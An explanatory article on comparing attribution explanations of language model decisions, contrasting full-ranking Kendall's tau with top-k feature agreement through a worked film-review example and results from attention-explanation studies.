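# Top-k token comparison and full-ranking correlation in evaluating explanations of language model decisions

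## How two explanations of one decision are compared

An attribution method is a way to explain a single decision of a machine learning model. It gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that software splits a text into before the model processes it. Much of the research concerns text classifiers, which sort a text into one of a few classes, such as positive and negative film reviews.

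Token scores can expose a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words even when its accuracy is high. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. The explanation of one decision gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

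Dozens of attribution methods now exist, and two of them applied to the same decision often give tokens different scores. One way to measure how far they agree is to correlate the two full rankings of tokens, from most to least important. Another is to check whether the few highest-scored tokens are the same. These two comparisons can lead to very different conclusions about the same pair of explanations.

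### What an attribution method returns

An attribution method assigns a score to each token in a sentence, and methods differ in how they compute it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, treat the scores in sentence order as the method's attribution profile for that sentence. Sorting the scores ranks the tokens, and the k tokens with the highest scores are the top-k tokens.

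A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Gradient methods compute the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the embedding changed slightly. The length of the gradient vector gives one score per token. A variant, gradient times input, takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe the plain gradient as measuring sensitivity and gradient times input as measuring saliency, the marginal effect of the word on the prediction. The distinction matters because a model can be highly sensitive to changes at a position where the current word contributed little to the prediction.

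Integrated Gradients corrects a flaw in the plain gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the flaw with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as embeddings of all zeros, to the real input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. The resulting scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

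LIME treats the model as a black box. It removes random sets of words from the text, records the model's output for each reduced version, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of words in an explanation at a constant K, so LIME's original explanations were already short lists.

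SHAP uses the Shapley value, which in cooperative game theory divides a payoff among players. If tokens are added to the input one at a time, a token's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that token is added, taken over all possible orders. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of tokens, 1,024 for a sentence of ten tokens and over a million for twenty, so most implementations approximate it. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), where they also proved that LIME's regression recovers Shapley values under a particular choice of weights and with no penalty on complexity.

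Leave-one-out is the simplest erasure method. It removes one token, runs the model again, and takes the change in output as that token's score. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied erasure to words, phrases, and parts of the network's internal representations. Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 runs of the model for a text of n tokens. Bastings and Filippova point out a weakness of erasure in general: a text with a token removed may look unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because the text is odd rather than because the token was important.

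Attention weights are a different case because nobody designed them as explanations. The network's attention mechanism combines the tokens' representations into a weighted average, and reading off the weights takes almost no extra work. But the weights describe a single point in the computation, and Bastings and Filippova object that by then each token's representation may already contain information from the other tokens.

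Given these differences, two methods can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which limits the output, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. A single method can also give different answers when the baseline changes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply Integrated Gradients to the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second input receives all of it because only that input has changed.

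Raw scores from different methods are also on different scales. A LIME score is a coefficient in a linear model, whereas SHAP scores divide up a predicted probability. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools, and 24 considered the values from different methods not directly comparable. This is a good reason to compare the order of the tokens, or the set of top tokens, rather than the raw scores.

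### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two criteria for a good explanation that earlier work often did not distinguish. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning.

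An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something.

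The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters more now that large language models can fluently explain their own answers on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) describes these self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and warns that their plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness. Experiments in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found plausible but unfaithful explanations by comparing the concepts that most affected a model's answers with those its explanations mentioned. But in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour more accurately when they had its self-explanations, and for the best-performing models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. This result fits the view that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

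Comparing an attribution method's output with words highlighted by human annotators helps assess plausibility. Comparing the outputs of two attribution methods doesn't directly measure plausibility or faithfulness, only how similar the outputs are, and similarity is itself hard to define.

### One pair of explanations, two numbers

In an invented example, a classifier labels the ten-token film review "The plot drags but the acting is superb throughout ." as positive. Two attribution methods, A and B, explain the decision by scoring each token. The scores are magnitudes, so they show how much a token mattered but not whether it counted for or against the positive label.

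| Token | Score from A | Rank in A | Score from B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | .03 | 9 | .07 | 6 |
| plot | .08 | 5 | .01 | 10 |
| drags | .40 | 2 | .50 | 2 |
| but | .20 | 4 | .22 | 4 |
| the | .04 | 8 | .06 | 7 |
| acting | .30 | 3 | .25 | 3 |
| is | .05 | 7 | .05 | 8 |
| superb | .90 | 1 | .80 | 1 |
| throughout | .07 | 6 | .03 | 9 |
| . | .02 | 10 | .09 | 5 |

Both methods rank "superb" first, then "drags", "acting" and "but". They put the other six tokens in exactly opposite orders.

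The usual way to compare the full rankings is Kendall's tau, the measure that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used to set attention weights against gradients and leave-one-out scores. It goes through every possible pair of tokens. A pair is concordant if both methods rank the same token of the two higher, and discordant if they rank the two in opposite order. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n tokens,

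tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2).

The denominator is the number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and equal numbers of concordant and discordant pairs give 0. Versions of tau differ in how they handle tied scores. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024), for instance, defines a strict version in which a pair tied in only one ranking counts as discordant. Neither A nor B contains a tie, so the choice of version makes no difference here.

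Ten tokens form 45 pairs. The 6 pairs among the top four tokens are all concordant. So are the 24 pairs that join a top token to one of the other six, since both methods rank all four top tokens above the rest. The 15 pairs among the other six tokens are all discordant. The methods therefore agree on the order of 30 of the 45 pairs, or two thirds, and tau is (30 − 15) / 45, or 0.33.

The comparison of top tokens needs a value of k. With k = 4, the cutoff falls at a visible gap in both profiles: A's scores drop from .20 to .08 and B's from .22 to .09. Krishna and colleagues define feature agreement as the number of tokens that appear in both top-k sets, divided by k:

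feature agreement = (tokens shared by the two top-k sets) / k.

The top tokens are those with the largest magnitude, so a word such as "drags", which probably counted against a positive label, can still be in the set. Here the two sets are identical, so feature agreement is 4/4, or 1.

The same two explanations therefore agree completely by one measure and rather weakly by the other. The measures differ because tau gives every pair of tokens the same weight, 1/45. In A's ranking, swapping "plot" and "throughout", which differ in score by .01, would lower tau as much as swapping "superb" and "drags", which differ by .50. All 15 discordant pairs are among tokens that score .09 or less, which together account for only about 14% of the total score in A and 15% in B.

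Tau also cannot show where in the ranking two methods disagree. Suppose a third method keeps A's order except that "drags" falls to seventh place and "superb" to last. This also produces 15 discordant pairs, so its tau with A is the same 0.33, although a reader would easily notice that A's highest-ranked word is now the lowest. Feature agreement at k = 4, however, falls to 0.5, because only "acting" and "but" remain in both sets.

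Feature agreement doesn't account for anything below the cutoff or for the order of the tokens above it. If B had ranked "but" first and "superb" fourth, with the same four tokens on top, the score would still be 1.

The pattern in the invented example also occurs in real models. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows heatmaps from several methods explaining one decision of a sentiment classifier, with brighter colours marking higher scores. The heatmaps look broadly alike, and all but one of the methods highlight the word "technically". Yet the average Kendall's tau across the methods for that sentence is 0.01, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the rankings had almost nothing in common.

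Some other measures, such as rank-biased overlap and Pearson correlation, need no cutoff. But most of the dispute is about top-k comparison and full-ranking correlation. For the film review, the question is whether 0.33 or 1 better describes how alike the explanations are. The answer depends on whether the order of "plot", "throughout", "is" and the other low-scored tokens carries any information about the model. It also depends on whether anyone could have justified a cutoff of four tokens before seeing the scores.

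## Comparing the whole ranking: the case for it and the objection from unimportant tokens

In the film review, Kendall's tau was only 0.33 because it counted all ten tokens, including six that neither method scored above .09. Counting those six seems like a mistake here, where we can see the scores. However, a researcher who compares thousands of explanations can't inspect each one, and there are good reasons to count every token.

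### Reasons to use every token

Full-ranking correlation, such as Kendall's tau, does not require choosing k. Attribution methods score tokens without marking where the important ones end, so a top-k comparison depends on a cutoff that the researcher has to choose. A researcher could also try several cutoffs and report only the one that gives the result they prefer.

A cutoff also discards scores. With k = 4, the comparison includes the fourth-ranked token and ignores the fifth, even if their scores differ by only a thousandth. This matters most when the evidence is spread thinly over a text. A classifier may label a long review negative because of thirty mildly negative words, none of which stands out. If two explanation methods rank those thirty words in a similar order, their agreement is meaningful.

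Research on image classifiers used this reasoning early. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) calls rank correlation a natural measure because interpretation methods rank all of the features. It also measures the overlap of the top k, because often only the most important features help explain anything. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) says that an explanation is mainly useful for how it ranks the parts of the input, and so treats rank correlation as the obvious way to compare two explanations. Both papers use Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from the rank numbers, whereas Kendall's tau counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in the same or opposite order.

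Rank correlation has a fixed chance level too. If two methods ordered the tokens at random, the expected tau would be 0 for a text of any length, whereas the chance level of feature agreement depends on both k and the length. The spread around 0 is also known. For n tokens without ties, the standard deviation of tau under random ordering is

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) ),

which is 0.17 for 19 tokens and 0.05 for 179. At the usual 5% level, a sentence of 19 tokens therefore needs a tau of about 0.33 to count as significant, and a review of 179 tokens needs only about 0.10.

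Full-ranking correlation has a fixed chance level and nothing to tune, so results from different studies should be comparable if the studies compute it in the same way. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), for example, replaces every negative Spearman value with 0 before averaging. The chance level then varies with sentence length, and random rankings of 19-word sentences would average about 0.09 instead of 0.

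### The attention experiment

The best-known use of full-ranking correlation on language models is Jain and Wallace's test of attention weights. Many papers had presented these weights as showing which words a model relied on. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained predictions, they should correlate with other measures of word importance.

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces an internal representation, or hidden state, for each position. Each hidden state can reflect any of the other words in the text. The model predicts from the attention-weighted average of these states.

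For each test example, they correlated the attention weights with two sets of scores. The first was the size of the gradient for each word, in effect the absolute value of gradient times input. It measures how the output would respond to a small change in a word if the attention weights stayed fixed. The second was leave-one-out, which measured the change in output as half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

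They also trained a much simpler model, which they called the average encoder. It passes each word's embedding through one small layer, without any information from the neighbouring words, and then applies attention in the same way.

Seven of the datasets were for binary classification: film review sentences (SST), full film reviews (IMDB), tweets about adverse drug reactions, news articles (AG News), newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one from patients with and without diabetes and the other from patients with two types of anemia. The others were for question answering (CNN and three bAbI tasks) and for inference between two sentences (SNLI). The table gives mean taus, separately for each class or task where there were several.

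| Dataset | Average tokens | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, average encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | .40 / .38 | .34 / .33 | .69 / .69 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 20 | .45 / .45 | .29 / .40 | .71 / .71 |
| AG News | 36 | .42 / .35 | .35 / .32 | .77 / .75 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | .08 / .13 | .05 / .14 | .65 / .66 |
| IMDB | 179 | .37 / .37 | .30 / .31 | .65 / .66 |
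| Diabetes | 1,858 | .47 / .38 | .44 / .38 | .68 / .68 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | .42 / .43 | .42 / .44 | .81 / .81 |
| SNLI | 14 | .36 / .42 / .40 | .44 / .43 / .44 | .54 / .59 / .53 |
| CNN | 761 | .20 | .16 | .48 |
| bAbI 1 / 2 / 3 | 8 / 67 / 421 | .23 / .17 / .30 | .23 / .11 / .31 | .66 / .84 / .76 |

Every mean tau for the BiLSTM is below 0.5, while the average encoder's mean tau is between 0.65 and 0.81 on every classification dataset. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights in the BiLSTM agree only weakly and inconsistently with standard measures of importance.

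Jain and Wallace also reported how often the correlation was statistically significant, which they note depends largely on length. Attention and gradients correlated significantly in 58–59% of SST sentences and in 99–100% of IMDB reviews, although the average tau was almost the same in both datasets. A significant tau on a long document shows that the two rankings have something in common, but not that they are alike.

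Critics fiercely disputed much of the rest of Jain and Wallace's paper, but not this experiment. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called the correlation results convincing. They disputed a separate experiment, in which Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, also reports that the critics accepted both the setup and the finding.

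Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention hardly matters on some of the datasets. When they retrained the model with equal weights on every position, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. If a model does just as well with equal weights, the order of its learned weights may be largely arbitrary, which could help explain the very low taus on 20 Newsgroups. This can't be the whole explanation, because attention matters just as little on AG News, where the taus are 0.35 and 0.42.

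### How far unimportant tokens can lower tau

Jain and Wallace themselves raised the main objection to their measure. Irrelevant words may add noise to Kendall's tau and artificially lower it, so attention might agree well with the other measures on the top few words even when the overall correlation is low.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that two methods rank the same m tokens at the top, in the same order, and put the remaining n − m tokens in unrelated random orders. There are C(n, 2) = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of tokens in total. Every pair that includes at least one of the top m tokens is concordant. The C(n − m, 2) pairs within the tail are as likely to be discordant as concordant, so on average they contribute nothing. The expected correlation is therefore

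expected tau = 1 − C(n − m, 2) / C(n, 2).

With four agreed tokens, this gives 0.37 for a text of 20 tokens, 0.08 for 100 and 0.04 for 179. For long texts the formula is close to 2m/n, so doubling the length roughly halves the expected tau. For the ten-token film review, the formula gives 0.67. The actual value was lower because the two methods ranked the tail in exactly opposite orders, which lowers tau more than random orders would.

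Two explanations of a long review can rank the same four decisive words highest, in the same order, and still have a full-ranking correlation close to zero.

The formula also lets us check the attention results. The next table compares the observed taus between attention and gradients with the tau expected if only four tokens agreed. The last column uses the formula in reverse to show how many top tokens would have to agree perfectly, with the rest ranked randomly, to produce the observed tau. The figures are rough because lengths vary within each dataset.

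| Dataset | Average tokens | Expected tau if four tokens agree | Observed tau | Agreed tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | .39 | .38–.40 | 4 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 20 | .37 | .45 | 5 |
| AG News | 36 | .21 | .35–.42 | 7–8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | .07 | .08–.13 | 5–8 |
| IMDB | 179 | .04 | .37 | 37 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | .004 | .38–.47 | about 400–500 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | .004 | .42–.43 | about 530 |

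On SST, the observed values are almost exactly what perfect agreement on four words and pure noise elsewhere would produce. Moderate agreement across the whole sentence would produce the same values, so they don't prove that attention and gradients agree on the top four words. But a tau of 0.4 on short sentences is no evidence that the top words differ. The same goes for 20 Newsgroups, where the very low tau is about what agreement on five to eight words would produce.

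On IMDB, by contrast, the observed tau is about nine times the expected one and varies little between reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.07 or 0.08. A random tail could explain these values only if attention and gradients agreed perfectly on the top 37 words. They are much more likely to agree to some extent throughout the review, so the tail there is not pure noise. The hospital records fit the random-tail model even less well, because they would require perfect agreement on 500 words, which is too many to count as the top of an explanation.

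Unimportant tokens cause a different problem when a low tau is the desired result. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests attribution methods for transformer text classifiers by explaining two different classes for the same text and computing Kendall's tau between the explanations. A method that ranks the words the same way for both classes gives the user little information about the decision, so a tau near 1 is good evidence of a problem. Several attention-based methods scored close to 1, while methods whose average fell below 0.05 appeared to pass. On a text of 179 tokens, however, a method could give both classes the same four top words and still score 0.04 if the rest of the ranking changed at random. A tau near 0 on a long text is therefore weak evidence that the explanations differ in their most important words.

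### Do the replies meet the objection?

Jain and Wallace offered two reasons to think that noise did not cause their low correlations. First, gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated with each other much better than attention did with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, although noise from irrelevant words should lower that correlation too. Second, attention correlated much better with the other measures in the average encoder than in the BiLSTM, with a gain of about 0.375 for leave-one-out.

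Noise need not affect all three sets of scores equally, although the comparison between gradients and leave-one-out assumes that it does. Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a word, and leave-one-out measures how it responds to removing the word completely, so the two may well rank even the unimportant words similarly. If the order of small attention weights is arbitrary, it will lower both correlations that involve attention but not the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out.

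In a text of 179 tokens, only 4.4% of all pairs include one of the top four, so turning every one of those pairs from concordant to discordant would lower tau by just 0.09. If gradients and leave-one-out beat attention by 0.2 in tau on a text of that length, the difference is real, but more than half of it has to come from the order of the other 175 tokens, which no user would look at.

The average encoder is a weaker comparison than it looks, because its design ties attention to the other scores. Each word affects the output only through its own representation, multiplied by its attention weight. With the weights held fixed, the gradient score of a word is therefore

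gradient score = attention weight × sensitivity of the output to that word's own representation.

In this model, every word's attention weight is a factor in the score it is supposed to predict. Jain and Wallace acknowledge in a footnote that one would expect a higher correlation with gradients here, because the output has a direct path back to each word. Leave-one-out scores are similarly linked to attention, since removing a word with attention weight α shifts the weighted average by α/(1 − α) times the difference between that average and the word's representation. Words with more attention therefore tend to cause larger changes. In the BiLSTM, however, a word also influences the hidden states at other positions, and its gradient depends on their attention weights too.

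The average encoder has a tau of 0.81 on records of more than 2,000 tokens, so one version of the objection, that length alone forces the correlation down, is wrong. Tau is high when two scores order the tokens similarly throughout the ranking. But we can't tell from this result whether the BiLSTM's attention disagrees with gradients about the important words or only about the rest.

So the replies support the claim that, over the whole ranking, attention in a BiLSTM resembles gradients less than leave-one-out does, and less than attention in a simpler model does. They do not support a threshold below which attention fails as an explanation. Jain and Wallace say that how strong the correlation should be is subjective, and that there may still be strong agreement on the top k features alone.

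### Newer methods and a transformer

If a low tau counts against attention, it should matter how strongly established attribution methods correlate with one another. Neely and colleagues measured these correlations for LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. The SHAP approximations are Grad-SHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT.

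They explained the predictions of two models, a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and the compact transformer DistilBERT. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout to combine the attention weights of all layers into one score per token. They trained each model three times from different random seeds and explained 500 test examples per model from each of five datasets. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, MNLI and SNLI contain sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and the Quora dataset contains question pairs labeled by whether they are duplicates. They left out IMDb reviews longer than 240 tokens to save computing time.

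The table gives the mean tau for some of the pairs on three of the datasets.

| Methods compared | SST-2, BiLSTM | SST-2, DistilBERT | IMDb, BiLSTM | IMDb, DistilBERT | MNLI, BiLSTM | MNLI, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | .11 | .05 | .22 | .18 | .25 | .19 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | .50 | .29 | .65 | .11 | .33 | .18 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | .87 | .05 | .73 | .14 | .50 | .22 |
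| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | .97 | .50 | .94 | .55 | .81 | .48 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | .81 | .04 | .70 | .11 | .40 | .18 |

The correlations in the table depend most on the choice of model. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT rank the words of an SST-2 sentence almost identically for the BiLSTM and almost independently for DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same Shapley values, but their correlation falls from 0.81 for the BiLSTM to 0.04 for DistilBERT. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports averages over all five datasets, leaving out each SHAP variant's comparison with the method it builds on. The attribution methods' average correlation with one another was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Their average correlation with attention was 0.18 for the BiLSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT.

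These averages weaken the case for using tau as a test that attention must pass. On DistilBERT, attention agrees with the attribution methods slightly better than they agree with one another, so if low tau counts against attention, it counts against every method on that model. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations, partly because they doubted that a single ideal ranking exists.

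The noisy tail explains some of the low values but not others. On IMDb, LIME and Integrated Gradients have a tau of 0.105 for DistilBERT. In a 150-token review, perfect agreement on the top eight words, with the rest ordered at random, would give the same tau, so the two methods might agree quite well on the important words. On SST-2, however, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have a tau of 0.05. In a 19-token sentence, agreement on the top word alone, with the rest ordered at random, would give 0.11 on average, or slightly less once DistilBERT has split rarer words into pieces. A noisy tail alone therefore can't explain an average of 0.05. For many of these sentences, the two methods must also disagree about the top word or order the remaining words in opposite ways.

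For the BiLSTM, LIME and Integrated Gradients have a tau of 0.65 on IMDb, even though they work in entirely different ways. This is hard to explain unless both pick up real differences between words far down the ranking. Neely and colleagues ran LIME with only 1,000 altered versions of each text, which could make the coefficients of minor words unreliable. But they used the same number for both models, so this can't by itself explain the drop to 0.105.

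Tau also varies a good deal around its average. For Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on SST-2, its standard deviation for DistilBERT is 0.19, only slightly more than the 0.17 that random ordering of 19 tokens would produce. The tau of a single short sentence is therefore weak evidence of how well the two methods agree.

In a second set of heatmaps from Neely and colleagues, DistilBERT has to relate two sentences from MNLI, "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help". The methods highlight different words, and the average tau is 0.05. In the "technically" example, the methods looked alike, yet the average tau was 0.01. Both values are so close to zero that the difference between them means nothing, so tau does not separate the case of visible agreement from the case of visible disagreement.

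A partial replication also shows that results can be hard to compare between studies. In *Thermostat*, Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021) published more than 200,000 explanations and used them to compare LIME with Integrated Gradients on BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives. They found a tau of 0.10 on MNLI and 0.03 on IMDb, while Neely and colleagues had found 0.18 and 0.105. Agreement was lower on IMDb in both studies, and Feldhus and colleagues considered their result a reasonable reproduction, citing the different model and their use of the full datasets.

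But the two studies calculated tau differently. Neely and colleagues calculated it for each text and averaged the results, while the code in *Thermostat* joins the scores of all texts into one list and calculates a single tau. Almost every pair in that list consists of words from two different reviews, so the result depends heavily on whether the methods give larger scores to the same reviews, and hardly at all on how they rank the words within a review.

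### Evidence about the tail itself

Low-scored tokens can also raise a correlation. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, researchers replaced the trained parameters of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the explanations changed. For Integrated Gradients on images of handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation with the original explanation stayed close to 1, which made the method seem to barely depend on what the network had learned.

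A reply, *A Note about* (2018), traces this to pixels that are the same in the image and the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the two, so it gives those pixels a score of zero whatever the network. When the same half of the scores are zero in both explanations, two otherwise random sets of positive scores have a Spearman correlation above 0.8. The reply recommends comparing only the pixels that differ from the baseline. Kendall's tau has the same weakness. In this example it would be about 0.67 if the formula leaves tied pairs out of the denominator, as is usual, and 0.5 if it divides by all pairs. The same problem would occur in text if a study ranked padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a standard length, along with the words.

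Full rankings also have a problem when several features carry nearly the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features are interchangeable, retraining the model with another random seed can reverse which of them it relies on more. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every retrained model, so it will contradict some of them. Averaging over many models avoids the contradiction but leaves the two features tied.

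The theorem concerns feature importance across a whole dataset, and explaining one decision by one fixed model involves no retraining. The theorem still gives a reason to distrust the exact order of tokens with nearly equal importance. A ranking without ties has to put "plot" above or below "throughout", even though there may be no stable basis in the model for either order.

Researchers have directly observed this kind of noise when measuring effects inside a model. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the predicted influence of internal features in a diffusion model with the change measured when the researchers intervened. The median Spearman correlation was 0.56 for features that process text and 0.69 for features that process images, although Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, was nearly the same for both. The strong influences closely matched the predictions. Among the weaker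 ones, features with the same predicted influence had actual effects that differed by more than a factor of ten, and noise determined their order.

The most direct evidence on words comes from *RIFT*, in which Jin, Dong and Li (2026) asked models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families to answer questions about a passage. In each prompt, they replaced 12 words, one at a time, with random words of a similar kind and measured how much each replacement changed the model's support for its answer. They did this twice with different replacements. If a word's effect were pure noise, the two measurements would be unrelated.

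On passages from Wikipedia, the two sets of effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 for the Qwen3 model and 0.63 for the Llama model. Jin and colleagues then excluded the answer word and the words that also appeared in the question. The remaining words had small effects, and the correlations fell to 0.43 and 0.44. On artificial lookup tasks, the correlations for words outside the relevant records were between 0.29 and 0.43. The order of the unimportant words is therefore much less reliable than the order of the whole set, but it still contains information.

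An attribution method can recover part of that information. Jin and colleagues propose a method that scores each word by the strongest single route through the model's attention from that word to the answer. On the Wikipedia passages, its scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.68 and 0.67 over all 12 words, and at 0.44 and 0.42 over the unimportant ones.

Most of the overall correlation, however, came from telling the few important words apart from the rest. A crude score that only marked the answer word and its question words reached 0.61 and 0.60. The sample of 12 also contained a much higher proportion of important words than the whole passage. In a full prompt of 200 tokens, nearly all the pairs that tau counts would consist of two unimportant words, whose effects the researchers could measure with a reliability of only about 0.4.

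## Comparing a fixed number of top tokens

If the order of unimportant words adds noise to Kendall's tau, a natural remedy is to compare only the top k words. Jain and Wallace only leave open the possibility of strong agreement on the top k, and add in parentheses that the trouble would be defining k and then measuring correlation between sets that are not identical. Neely and colleagues credit them with a much stronger claim, that comparing the top k would reduce noise, improve the correlation and better match users' interest in the most important words. Jain and Wallace did not run this comparison, predict that the correlation would improve, or mention users.

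Non-identical sets are a problem because a rank correlation needs two orderings of the same items. In the film review with k = 5, both methods have "superb", "drags", "acting" and "but" in their top five, but A's fifth token is "plot" and B's is the full stop. If we correlate only the four shared tokens, tau is 1, because we have dropped the only tokens on which the methods disagree. If we correlate all six tokens that appear in either top five, 14 of the 15 pairs are concordant and tau is 0.87. When two explanations share only two of their top five tokens, correlating just the shared tokens can only give a tau of 1 or −1. Feature agreement avoids the problem by counting the shared tokens and ignoring their order.

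### What users of explanations look at

The best argument for focusing on the top of the ranking comes from the people who read explanations. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies when they would say that two explanations disagree. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods.

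Twenty-one of the 25 participants (84%) called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" in an explanation, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. They considered two explanations to disagree if their top features differed. Eighteen participants (72%) also paid close attention to the order of the top features, and 19 (76%) to whether each one counted for or against the prediction. One participant had seen two explanations of a refused loan. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second, and the participant thought only the first gave grounds to trust the model. Sixteen participants (64%) checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

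These answers are a good reason to compare top features if the aim is to predict whether users will notice a conflict. They are weaker evidence about models, since a model may rely on thirty features even if a person can take in only ten. The participants' examples also came from loan decisions, and their habits may not carry over to text. Neely and colleagues point out that when two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, it is unclear which should rank higher. They suggest that this is why collections of human explanations normally mark words only as relevant or irrelevant. For text, then, there is a stronger case for comparing sets of top words than for comparing their order.

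### Measures for the top k

Krishna and colleagues turned the interview answers into six measures. Besides feature agreement, three of them concern the top k. Each counts the tokens that appear in both top-k sets, but only if they meet a further condition:

rank agreement = (shared tokens with the same rank in both explanations) / k

sign agreement = (shared tokens with the same sign in both explanations) / k

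signed rank agreement = (shared tokens with the same rank and the same sign) / k

In the film review, rank agreement at k = 4 is 1 because both methods put the top four tokens in the same order. Swapping "superb" and "but" in B's ranking would lower rank agreement to 0.5, since only "drags" and "acting" would keep their places. Feature agreement would stay the same.

Rank agreement is very sensitive to small shifts. Suppose B ranked "but" first instead of fourth and left the other three tokens in their original order. Those three would each drop one place, so rank agreement would be 0, even though both methods would have the same four tokens, with three in the same order.

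Sign agreement would be 0.75 if "drags" had a negative score in one explanation and a positive score in the other. This measure doesn't work with methods that return only magnitudes, such as the length of the gradient.

The other two measures apply to a set of features that the user chooses, such as salary and credit score. One is Spearman's correlation over that set. The other, pairwise rank agreement, is the share of pairs in the set that both explanations put in the same order. Someone reading a news article rarely has such a list in advance, so Krishna and colleagues computed both measures over all the words when they tested text. This makes them full-ranking measures. If there are no ties, pairwise rank agreement, p, contains exactly the same information as Kendall's tau:

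tau = 2p − 1.

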